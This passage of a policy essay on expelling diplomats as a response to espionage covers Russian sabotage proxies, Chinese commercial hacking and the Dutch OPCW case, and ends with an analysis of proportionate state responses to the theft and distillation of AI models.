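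McCallum's explanation is only partly convincing, because setting fire to a warehouse does not produce the secret information that an embassy officer collects. Russia wanted to disrupt supplies to Ukraine because of the war, and would have wanted this even with fully staffed embassies. The GRU had also used travelling officers for violent operations before, including in Salisbury. The expulsions may help explain whom Russia hired, but not why it wanted sabotage. They better explain the surveillance plots against opponents of the Russian government that MI5 says it has disrupted, since embassy officers could have done some of that work.

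The number of cases has grown. MI5's investigations of threats from foreign states rose by 48 per cent in the year to October 2024, and the number of people it was investigating for such activity rose by 35 per cent in the following year. The two figures measure different things, and both include cases linked to Iran and China. In 2025 MI5 reported tracking more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran in a single year, so Russia cannot account for the whole increase.

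McCallum said that the growing danger from Russia and other states had forced MI5 to "pare back" its work against terrorism, according to MCAC's *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024). This suggests that expulsions had not lightened MI5's work, since it should otherwise have had more people to spare.

Estonia's security service, KAPO, caught a record number of people acting for Russian intelligence in 2025. Its director general, Margo Palloson, wrote in KAPO's *Annual Review 2025–2026* (2026) that this reflected effective prevention and did not mean that the threat had grown. McCallum, by contrast, treated a rise in cases as evidence of danger. Either interpretation could be right, because the number of people caught depends on both how many are spying and how hard the police are looking.

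SUPO has also warned that attributing too many incidents to Russia makes Russian activity appear more extensive than it is. Arson by hired strangers is particularly easy to misjudge, because the person who lights the fire may not know who is paying, and an ordinary criminal fire may look much the same.

### Hacking and work from inside Russia

According to The Independent, SUPO said in 2023 that Russia had traditionally spied abroad mainly through officers under official cover, and that Moscow was using hacking, among other methods, to make up for losing them. Three years later, SUPO saw no prospect that attempts to hack Finnish targets would decline.

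Hacking would probably have grown even without the expulsions. SUPO describes China as a persistent hacker of Finnish targets too, although European countries had not expelled hundreds of Chinese officials. Finnish officials blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for breaking into their parliament's computers in 2020. Russia and China both hack because it lets them collect information from a distance. The expulsions may have made Russia more dependent on a method it was already using.

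Russian services also recruit and direct people without leaving Russia. *Recruitment Without Borders* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's summary of the Estonian review, reports that all three main Russian services work mostly this way. KAPO has detected attempts in Russia to recruit Estonians who had crossed the border.

One Estonian case suggests that an intelligence service may have little need of an embassy. In 2019 Svetlana Burceva, an Estonian citizen, enrolled in a master's programme in information warfare in occupied Crimea. According to KAPO's account, which is based on public court hearings, Roman Romachev, a lecturer there and a reserve officer of the FSB, then directed her through messaging apps. He asked her to write an analysis predicting Europe's decline and published a book with her under a false name. When they agreed to meet in Moscow, she sent her husband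 instead. An Estonian court sentenced her to six years for treason and breaking sanctions, and she appealed to the Supreme Court in November 2025. Expelling a diplomat from Tallinn would not have interrupted her work, but it was mostly propaganda, so the case is better evidence about influence operations than about the theft of secrets.

A state can also send an expelled officer abroad again in a different role. Poland expelled the Russian military attaché Eduard Shishmakov in 2014. Riehle recounts that in 2017 Polish officials recognised him as "Eduard Shirokov", whom investigators had linked to an attempted coup in Montenegro. He had gone there without diplomatic cover and disappeared before anyone could arrest him.

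There is less public evidence of a turn to deep-cover officers. McCallum's 2022 and 2025 speeches do not mention them, but this proves little because MI5 would be unlikely to publicize an investigation of one. But the objection MI5 raised in 1971 still applies. Such officers are hard to run, and Russia could not quickly train enough of them to replace hundreds of people.

### What the expelling states lost

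A full account would subtract the intelligence that the expelling states could no longer gather in Moscow. Services do not publish how many of their own officers they lose there, so Moore's "half" includes only Russia's losses. Britain expelled nobody in the spring of 2022, and the embassies of countries such as Poland and Germany faced Russia's retaliation for the reduction that Moore praised.

Ordinary diplomats were a large part of the loss. CSIS argued in 2022 that embassy reporting had become more valuable because Russia was dismantling its independent media, leaving outsiders with fewer ways to understand the country.

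Expelling a known intelligence officer also deprives the host country of information about spying at home. The officer could have led it to his agents, and it may soon face a successor it does not recognise.

### The case for and the case against

The best argument for expulsion is that embassy officers can do work that hired proxies cannot. Codevilla described Soviet officers in Washington as scouts who found, assessed and recruited government officials and opinion leaders. An embassy post provides the time, social standing and plausible reason to meet people that this work requires. A petty criminal recruited online is unlikely to get to know a defence ministry official over several years. McCallum said that relying on proxies made Russian operations less professional and easier to disrupt. Proxies also lack diplomatic immunity, so Britain could imprison the six Bulgarians for acts that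 would only have allowed it to expel a diplomat.

Opponents can answer that expulsions are least likely to affect the most damaging spies. Prime met his handlers abroad, Hanssen needed hardly any contact, and a hacker may never enter the country. Other agents may outlast an expulsion, like the one in Belgium whom the KGB had recruited in 1967. Meanwhile the expelling state has lost diplomats and perhaps its own sources in Moscow. Its security service must also identify new officers, and the other government still wants to spy.

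The evidence better supports a limited version of the first argument, that large expulsions can disrupt spying run from embassies for several years if the host also keeps replacements out. Britain did this after 1971 and again after 2018. Single expulsions probably achieve much less, as British officials found in the 1960s. Nobody has shown that total losses of secret information fall by a similar amount, and nothing suggests that expulsion has changed Soviet or Russian policy on spying. Säkerhetspolisen, the Swedish security service, still considered Russia the greatest threat to Sweden in its 2025–2026 review and expected the situation to worsen over the next few years.

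### What data would decide it

Better evidence would have to cover more than the number of people sent home.

| Sense in which an expulsion might work | Evidence usually available | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer officers | Expulsion totals and occasional estimates, such as Finland's | Identified officers in each country every year, including replacements |
| Fewer agents | Arrests and convictions | Dates on which the other service recruited, met and dropped each agent |
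| Less information taken | Damage from the few agents who are caught | Losses to agents and to hacking, before and after |
| A changed policy | Public statements | Internal orders and budgets of the other service |

Much of the evidence on whether expulsions reduce spying is in the files of the service that lost its officers. Outsiders usually get it years later, from defectors or opened archives, so historians can say more about the expulsions of 1971 than those of 2022.

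Comparing countries could still help show whether expulsions pushed Russia towards hired saboteurs. If they did, sabotage should have grown faster after 2022 in countries that expelled many officials than in similar countries that expelled few. The comparison would be difficult, because governments that expelled many Russians also tended to give Ukraine strong support, which is itself a reason for Russia to attack them. The Czech Republic, which removed most of Russia's staff in 2021, several months before the invasion, may be a better case. A yearly record of the Russian agents its services detected would give some idea of what happened before the war changed Russian priorities, though it would miss agents nobody caught.

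## Answers to theft by hacking, 2014 to 2021

The United States is not publicly known to have expelled a Chinese diplomat between 1987 and 2019, although for much of that time American officials accused China of stealing trade secrets on a huge scale by hacking. The hackers worked in China, so expelling Chinese embassy staff would not have removed them. From 2014 Washington tried criminal charges, a threat of sanctions, an agreement between presidents, the closure of a consulate and public accusations made jointly with allies. The Netherlands, by contrast, caught Russian hackers on its own territory in 2018 and could send them home.

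### Charges against five Chinese officers

In February 2013 an American security company traced years of theft from businesses to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Redline Drawn*, a 2016 report by the same company, by then part of FireEye, says the exposure helped Washington confront Beijing until Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to America's own hacking.

On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the unit with hacking five companies and a trade union. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer stole pipe designs for a nuclear power plant while Westinghouse, the American builder, was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. Another took thousands of files from the solar panel maker SolarWorld, including its costs and its lawyers' messages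 about a trade case. The unit also allegedly assigned an officer to build a "secret" database on the iron and steel industries for a state-owned firm. If true, this is the most telling allegation, because the army would have been working directly for a company, while the other thefts were only useful to one.

The charges against the five officers were the first the United States had brought against foreign state employees for this kind of hacking. The officers were in China, and in *A New Old Threat* Segal and Laskai see little chance that indicted hackers will face trial unless they travel to a country that would extradite them. The charges put names and evidence on record, which a government expelling a diplomat need not do. Beijing also had no expulsion to match, though it warned that the charges put cooperation with the United States at risk.

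### Spying for the state and stealing for companies

The charges depended on a distinction that American officials draw between hacking for national security and hacking to steal secrets that help a state's companies compete. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, explains that Washington accepted the first but thought the second irresponsible.

The distinction suits the United States, because a country whose companies lead in technology gives up less by promising not to steal from competitors than a country trying to catch up does. Beijing called the American complaints hypocritical, especially after Snowden revealed how widely the United States spied.

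The distinction between commercial and national security espionage would also be hard to apply even if both governments were sincere, because many technologies have civilian and military uses. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, which a state could want for its armed forces or its manufacturers, and says an investigator often cannot tell which without seeing what happens to the stolen data. State ownership of large companies makes the distinction even harder to draw in China. The United States weakened its own position under President Donald Trump, when, as Burke notes, officials began to treat economic security as part of national security. By that reasoning, a Chinese official could defend stealing semiconductor designs as a security measure.

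The distinction between military and commercial spying has never limited expulsions. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a host country remove a diplomat for any kind of spying. When France expelled Soviet officers in 1983, it did not need to establish whether they wanted its technology for weapons or for factories.

### The promise of September 2015

In April 2015 President Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on people and companies that profited from hacking. By late summer newspapers were reporting that his government was preparing to use this power against China, weeks before President Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington. Segal and Laskai write that sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

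On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), also provides for ministerial meetings twice a year and a hotline. It sets out no way to check whether either side kept the promise and no penalty for breaking it. Obama kept open the option of sanctions. In the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he says the question now is "are words followed by actions?"

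According to Brookings' *A new type of cyber relations*, China had not agreed before the summit that stealing intellectual property for commercial use was unacceptable, and a joint working group set up in 2013 had been disbanded. Two months after the summit, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted almost the same wording. China also made similar commitments to Britain, Canada and Australia. Officially, Beijing no longer rejected the American distinction, but the two presidents had not defined it precisely.

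### How far the hacking fell

FireEye published the best-known measurement nine months later. It reviewed 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were into US networks. Segal and Laskai read its chart as showing a fall from sixty active break-ins in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 per cent in two years and reported that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

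The timing makes it doubtful that the agreement caused the fall. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit and soon after the charges against the five officers. Those charges may have had more effect than their critics expected. But Xi was also centralising the army's hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for private ends. FireEye credits these reforms, public exposure and American pressure together, and its data cannot separate their effects.

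The size of the fall is uncertain too. FireEye could count only the break-ins it knew about, mostly from its own customers and investigations. Hackers can go unnoticed in a network for a long time, so such a count will tend to be too low for the most recent months. FireEye also recorded 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, noted that the victims included semiconductor, aerospace and healthcare companies. In several of these cases FireEye saw no data leave the network, so they were not clear breaches of a promise about theft.

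By 2018 American officials were saying that the improvement had ended.

| Date | Who judged | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | President Trump, in a memorandum | China still conducts and supports theft from company networks |
| April 2018 | CNAS, a Washington research institute | Few intrusions since 2015 plainly broke the agreement's terms |
| July 2018 | William Evanina, head of American counter-intelligence | The agreement produced a "lull" |
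| November 2018 | Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency | China is "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement |
| November 2018 | U.S. Trade Representative | Theft has grown in frequency and sophistication since March |

The memorandum, printed in the Federal Register (2018), ordered action on tariffs, so by then the American answer to hacking was part of a trade dispute. The trade representative's finding, reported in FreightWaves' *USTR*, supported the same policy, so it should be treated with some caution. Evanina's comment comes from Defense One's *China Is Still Stealing America’s Business Secrets, US Officials Say* (2018). CNAS (2018) considered whether anyone could prove a violation of such vague terms, which is a narrower question than the officials addressed, and its answer is compatible with a good deal of theft.

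Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of the hacking. Chinese leaders may have planned all along to move it from the army to the more skilful Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence agency, and accepted the agreement because they would lose nothing by it during the changeover. Or they may have decided that, with Trump imposing tariffs and blocking Chinese investment, they had little to gain from keeping the promise. Either way, the agreement seems at most to have prolonged a pause of two or three years.

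### Four Russian officers in a car park

The Dutch case of 2018 was different because the hackers had to travel to their target, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Four GRU officers flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports, and an employee of the Russian embassy met them. The fullest account is the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*.

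The four men rented a Citroën and on Friday 13 April parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, with the boot facing the building. The boot held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network and capturing users' passwords, and the antenna was hidden under a jacket. Dutch military intelligence had noticed the men two days earlier, with help from a partner service. It stopped them that afternoon, while the equipment was running, and escorted them out of the country the same day.

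The men left behind equipment and data that made the attribution unusually strong. One had kept a receipt for a taxi to the airport from a street behind a GRU barracks in Moscow. A laptop had been in Lausanne in 2016 and in Kuala Lumpur in 2017, near offices investigating the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine. The men also had train tickets to Switzerland and had been researching a laboratory there that worked for the OPCW, so removing them probably stopped a second operation as well.

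The four men were visitors and held no post at the embassy. A diplomatic passport does not by itself give a visitor immunity, so the Dutch might have been able to prosecute them. The minister did not explain why they had not. The Dutch may have feared that Moscow would arrest a Dutch citizen to trade for them, as it had arrested Nicholas Daniloff in 1986.

The Dutch government kept the operation secret for almost six months while it continued to investigate. It went public on 4 October because the United States was about to charge Russian intelligence officers, which would have revealed the details anyway. The minister also wanted to expose the GRU's methods so that they would be harder to use again. The government summoned the Russian ambassador. Russia replied that its accusers were living in a fantasy, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018).

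According to the Dutch account, the same GRU unit had been involved in hacking the Democratic Party in 2016. Its officers were in Russia at the time, so Obama could not expel them. The Dutch could expel these four only because they had to be close to the wireless network they were targeting.

### Houston and Chengdu, 2020

On 21 July 2020 the United States announced charges against two Chinese hackers accused of trying to steal coronavirus vaccine research. The next day it confirmed that it had ordered China to close its consulate in Houston within 72 hours, according to MPR News' *U.S. orders China's Houston consulate to close* (2020). State Department spokeswoman Morgan Ortagus said the aim was "to protect American intellectual property" and Americans' private information.

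She gave no details. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported an allegation that Chinese agents had tried to steal data from medical institutions in Texas, including the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. If consular staff had helped to recruit researchers there, closing the Houston consulate was a direct response. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What closing a Chinese consulate means for US-China relations*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also mentioned the new charges against the hackers, but hackers in China do not need a consulate to break into a vaccine laboratory's network. The order came amid disputes over trade, technology, human rights and security, so hacking was probably only part of the motive.

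China IPR's *The IP Theft Nexus in the Houston Consulate Closing* (2020), a commentary on intellectual property in China, describes the frustration behind the closure. The Obama and Trump administrations had both found that the traditional tools did not work against theft backed by the Chinese state, and closing a consulate was at least a step Washington could take.

The Heritage Foundation's *Closure of China's Consulate in Houston Signals Continuing Decline in U.S.-China Relations* (2020) pointed out that closing a mission signals a broader downgrading of relations than expelling diplomats does, though the sudden order to close the Houston consulate would disrupt any spying run from it. The closure also removed visa officers and others whom nobody had accused. China called the order an "unprecedented escalation" and, as Yiu (2020) reported, threatened countermeasures. On 24 July it ordered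 the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu, which shut three days later. Neither country closed another consulate in reply.

### Blaming China for the Microsoft Exchange hack

In early March 2021 Microsoft disclosed flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that hackers had already used to break into tens of thousands of computers around the world. On 19 July the United States attributed the operation "with a high degree of confidence" to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The European Union, NATO, Britain and other allies criticised China the same day.

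Nobody is known to have been expelled. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) lists the American measures, including complaints to senior Chinese officials, technical advice to companies and charges against four MSS hackers. The charges concerned a separate campaign, whose targets included Ebola vaccine research. A government could have expelled a Chinese official quietly, but that would have added little to a campaign of public blame.

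Tucker (2021) reported in *Microsoft Exchange hack caused by China, U.S. and allies say* that there were no sanctions against the Chinese government either. Cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch called the lack of sanctions on Chinese hackers a "huge problem" that had lasted through four administrations, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks*.

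Three months earlier, President Biden had expelled ten Russian officials partly over the SolarWinds hack. The American distinction between kinds of spying does little to explain why he treated China differently, because both hacks reached private companies as well as government networks. Reporters asked Biden why he had punished Russia and not China, and he avoided the question. His spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, denied that economic considerations had held him back, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House defends Biden’s ‘coordinated’ response to Chinese government-sponsored hackers*.

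Her denial is hard to test, but the difference has other plausible explanations. The April expulsions were also a response to election interference, and Washington had by then expelled large numbers of Russians twice in five years. The administration wanted as many allies as possible to join its accusation against China. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021) warned that differences among those allies could still weaken the response, so a demand for expulsions might have led some of them to drop out.

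### What made expulsion available

| Case | Where the accused worked | Who or what had to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2014 | An army unit in China | Nobody |
| OPCW, 2018 | A parked car in The Hague | Four visiting officers |
| Houston, 2020 | Allegedly in Texas, besides two hackers in China | One consulate |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Presumably in China | Nobody |

The United States could legally have expelled Chinese diplomats in 2014 and 2021 too, but an expulsion could stop the theft only if the thieves were in the country. The Dutch expelled the hackers and kept their equipment. In Houston, Washington may have removed people who helped steal medical research, but it did not publish evidence of this. In 2014 and 2021, expulsions could only have punished China, because the diplomats expelled would not have done the hacking.

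Strong evidence did not make diplomatic punishment more likely. The United States published detailed allegations in 2014, and many governments joined its accusations in 2021, but it expelled nobody either time. It took its harshest diplomatic step, closing a Chinese consulate, in 2020 with almost no public evidence. By then it had become willing to let relations with China get worse and to lose a consulate in return. In 2015 Obama had wanted a successful summit, and the threat of sanctions got him a promise from Xi without either country losing a diplomat.

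## What a proportionate answer to AI model theft could be

An AI company owns several things worth stealing, and a thief needs a different kind of access for each. The most valuable are probably the model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, because whoever copies them can run the model. A rival might also want the training code, the designs of chips and data centres, or the model's behaviour, which outsiders can partly copy by asking the model a great many questions.

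| Target | What the thief gains | Who could take it | Public cases by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, without its owner's safety limits | Hackers, or employees with access | Few known thefts, and no public proof that a state took a leading American model |
| Training code | Help in training a similar model, for a thief with enough chips | Hackers or employees | Supercomputer software taken by a Google engineer |
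| Chip and data centre designs | Faster or cheaper computing | Hackers, employees or suppliers | Details of Google's AI chips, taken by the same engineer |
| A model's behaviour | Training material for a cheaper model | Anyone who can open many accounts | American accusations against Chinese companies, which China rejects |

In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to steal their model weights. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that reporters know of few successful thefts. Companies and governments may be keeping others secret, which is presumably why Khanna asked.

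AI model theft is a plausible danger even without a proven case. Security assessments cited by the *Financial Times* put OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, at or just below the third level of the research organisation RAND's five-level scale. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a company at that level can stop ordinary attacks but remains exposed to the most capable states. Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more in defending against them.

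### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model many questions and trains a smaller model to give similar answers. This can transfer selected skills, but not everything the stronger model can do, to a model that costs less to run, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies got round the American providers' regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests over many services so that no single provider would see the whole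 pattern.

Some details are doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates they gave cannot be right. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

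These mistakes do not refute the rest. Anthropic says it has disrupted attempts by seven Chinese laboratories since it first reported the problem in February, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic is not neutral either, because it competes with Chinese developers, but it is well placed to see how people use its service.

Distillation is not illegal, and breaking a provider's terms of use is normally a dispute between a company and its customer. But Anthropic alleges that distillation operations can involve fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud. The American case is therefore stronger against how some companies gained access to the models than against how they used the models' answers.

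China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as "a neutral technical approach" that American companies also use. It also threatened retaliation if Washington punished Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The charge of double standards has some support, since an American company, Thinking Machines, reportedly used a Moonshot model to produce early training data for its own model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to use, while the leading American companies mostly do not.

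The agencies also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered the copying, since a government may know what its companies are doing without directing them. The difference matters for any diplomatic response.

Washington has so far mostly complained and threatened. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation, said they were open to acting on conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, and committed to nothing concrete. That month the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying. In mid-November the Commerce Department was still referring reporters to such statements. A few days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded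 that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the data. Its report devotes about five pages to sharing information and strengthening defences, and about one to penalties for extraction.

### The engineer who took Google's designs

An insider committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The published descriptions of the files do not mention model weights.

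Prosecutors' count of the files rose from more than 500, the figure in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, to more than 1,000 in a revised 2025 indictment. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan, and one of its documents proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identity card at Google to make him appear to be in the office.

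In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only at the end of 2023, after the copying.

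The judge's two descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he called it systematic and brazen, and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions.

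On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, an investor that had bought a stake in it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions freeze the five entities' property under American control and forbid nearly all dealings with them, according to *October 19, 2026* (2026) on Mr. Sanctions, a blog that reproduces such notices. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

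Washington had first used the law behind these sanctions in February, against a Russian businessman and two companies accused of brokering an American firm's trade secrets, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes. The response to Ding's case fitted the evidence fairly well, because the court had found that he committed theft but found no proof that he meant to help a state, and Washington punished his company and its backers. No expulsion is publicly known to have followed.

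### Why expulsion fits badly

Expelling a Chinese diplomat would have removed nobody whom the United States has publicly accused in these cases. Companies can distil a model from anywhere with an internet connection. Ding lived in the United States as a permanent resident and went to China to raise money for himself. In 1983, by contrast, France could expel the officers who were collecting its technology.

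Expelling an officer stops them from collecting more intelligence, but it cannot bring back a copied file, and a thief who already has a model's weights needs nothing more from the victim's country. The thief may also have made several copies, so even a government that agreed to destroy the file could not easily prove that it had.

The direct victim of model theft is a company, which usually holds the first evidence and may prefer that customers and investors never hear of the theft. If the company does report it, it may want its government to weaken a competitor. A government that acts on the company's account risks turning a commercial dispute into a diplomatic one.

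The government may have better evidence that it cannot publish. If American hackers found stolen weights on a foreign server, for example, announcing it would show the thief which server they had entered. Allies and voters will still want a reason for the response, particularly if it goes further than one expulsion. Attribution may also become harder. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks more difficult to detect and punish.

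Finally, American companies keep their best models closed, while many Chinese companies publish theirs, so Beijing has less reason to fear that the United States will steal its weights in return. Diplomats are one of the few targets for retaliation that both governments have in each other's countries, so Beijing could easily match American expulsions. The exchange would do little to make American weights safer.

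### When an embassy officer recruits the insider

Expulsion would be a much more fitting response if an intelligence officer under official cover had recruited the thief. Few employees have access to a leading model's weights, and persuading one might take the patient contact that an embassy post allows. Gennady Zakharov was paying for information on artificial intelligence in New York in the 1980s, and in 2020 American officials alleged that China's Houston consulate had helped to steal research. Expelling the officer could interrupt a second theft even if the first had succeeded.

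The most prominent recent allegation, however, concerns someone who did not work at an embassy. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 during an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. The alleged spy, Alice Huang, who is not related to him, had been a senior executive of a Singapore company that did business with Nvidia.

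According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026), the *New York Times* reported American intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang. Beijing denies the allegation, American officials reportedly disagree about the evidence, and the Justice Department has reached no conclusion. Even if the allegation were true, the United States would have no diplomat to expel unless investigators found that one had directed her.

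### Nine possible answers

The Cold War exchanges of expulsions suggest four tests for a response to AI model theft. The other government should be able to count what was done to it, so that it can reply in kind. The government that imposed the response should be able to reverse it. The response should fall on the people responsible for the theft, and both governments should be able to stop retaliating without a long negotiation.

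| Answer | Countable? | Reversible? | Aimed at those responsible? | Easy to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsions | Yes, by person | Partly, by accepting successors | Only if an embassy officer took part | Yes |
| Consulate closures | Yes, by building | In theory, but seldom in practice | Rarely | Yes, after one each |
| Visa limits | Poorly, since refusals often stay private | Yes | Poorly | Yes, but the other side may not notice |
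| Indictments | Yes, by person | Seldom | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Sanctions on companies | Yes, by company | Yes | Mostly | Fairly |
| Chip controls | No | Yes | No, they cover an industry | No |
| Account bans | By the provider only | Yes | Mostly | Not applicable |
| Counter-hacking | No | Seldom | If the attribution is right | No |
| Sabotage of AI projects | No | No | Doubtful | No |

Visa limits would have been a particularly poor answer to Ding's case. He came to the United States as a student in 2010, twelve years before he copied anything. A rule strict enough to keep him out would also have kept out thousands of engineers who never stole anything.

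An indictment names people, and a court can test the evidence if the accused is within reach. The government can also lose, as the judge's August ruling showed. Expulsion avoids that risk, which helps a government with weak evidence but is a disadvantage for everyone else.

Sanctions are nearly as precise, and a government can lift them or set an end date. The October sanctions are less flexible, because the State Department regards them as compulsory once it finds significant theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They also reach investors, who may have known nothing about where a founder got his ideas.

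Chip controls would hurt most but are the worst fit as a punishment. On 16 November Washington announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Stopping Chinese companies from using such chips in data centres abroad, which was the aim, is a reasonable security purpose, but as a punishment the controls would also fall on companies in countries like Brazil that have stolen nothing.

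China has no equivalent chips to withhold, so it would probably retaliate by withholding something else. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November. Nobody can say how much gallium equals one chip licence, so neither government would know when the two responses were equal. Scarce chips also make distillation more attractive, because it reduces the computing power a developer needs.

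Account bans are the only measure that directly interrupts distillation, and providers can impose them without diplomacy. But the American agencies described Chinese companies that switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some developers also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with a model, which banning the developers' accounts cannot prevent. The agencies therefore advised providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copying would be less useful. This could harm innocent customers who merely ask a lot of questions, and they might never find out.

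Counter-hacking (breaking in to delete the stolen files or damage the thief's systems) raises a legal problem that expulsion avoids. Damaging computers in another country probably breaks an obligation to that country, so a government would have to justify it as a countermeasure against a wrong that country had committed. It would be hard to show that Beijing had committed a wrong if it merely knew what its companies were doing.

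*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argues that states will deter each other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects, first with covert cyberattacks on training and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

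Sabotage works badly as an answer to theft, whatever its merits against a bid for dominance. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, but running a finished one takes far less equipment, so the thief could move a copy elsewhere. Sabotage would disrupt the thief's next project but leave the stolen model working. It could also injure people, and Taylor's study of exposed spy operations found that violence was closely linked to lasting damage.

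### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Open models, whose makers publish the weights, trail the best closed models by roughly four months, according to a common estimate. If that holds, anyone could download a model about as good as the stolen one four months after the stolen model's release. If a thief copied the weights on the day of release and the advantage shrank evenly, he would have 75 per cent of it left after one month, 50 per cent after two and none after four.

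The American response to Ding was far slower than that. Police arrested him nearly two years after he began copying, and the sanctions on Zhisuan came more than four years after. If he had taken model weights, better models would have been freely available long before anyone punished him.

The estimate may understate what a thief gains, because a stolen model could have dangerous abilities that published models lack. The thief could also use the model during those months to speed up his own research, and the results would outlast the lead. Chip designs and training methods probably keep their value longer than any single set of weights.

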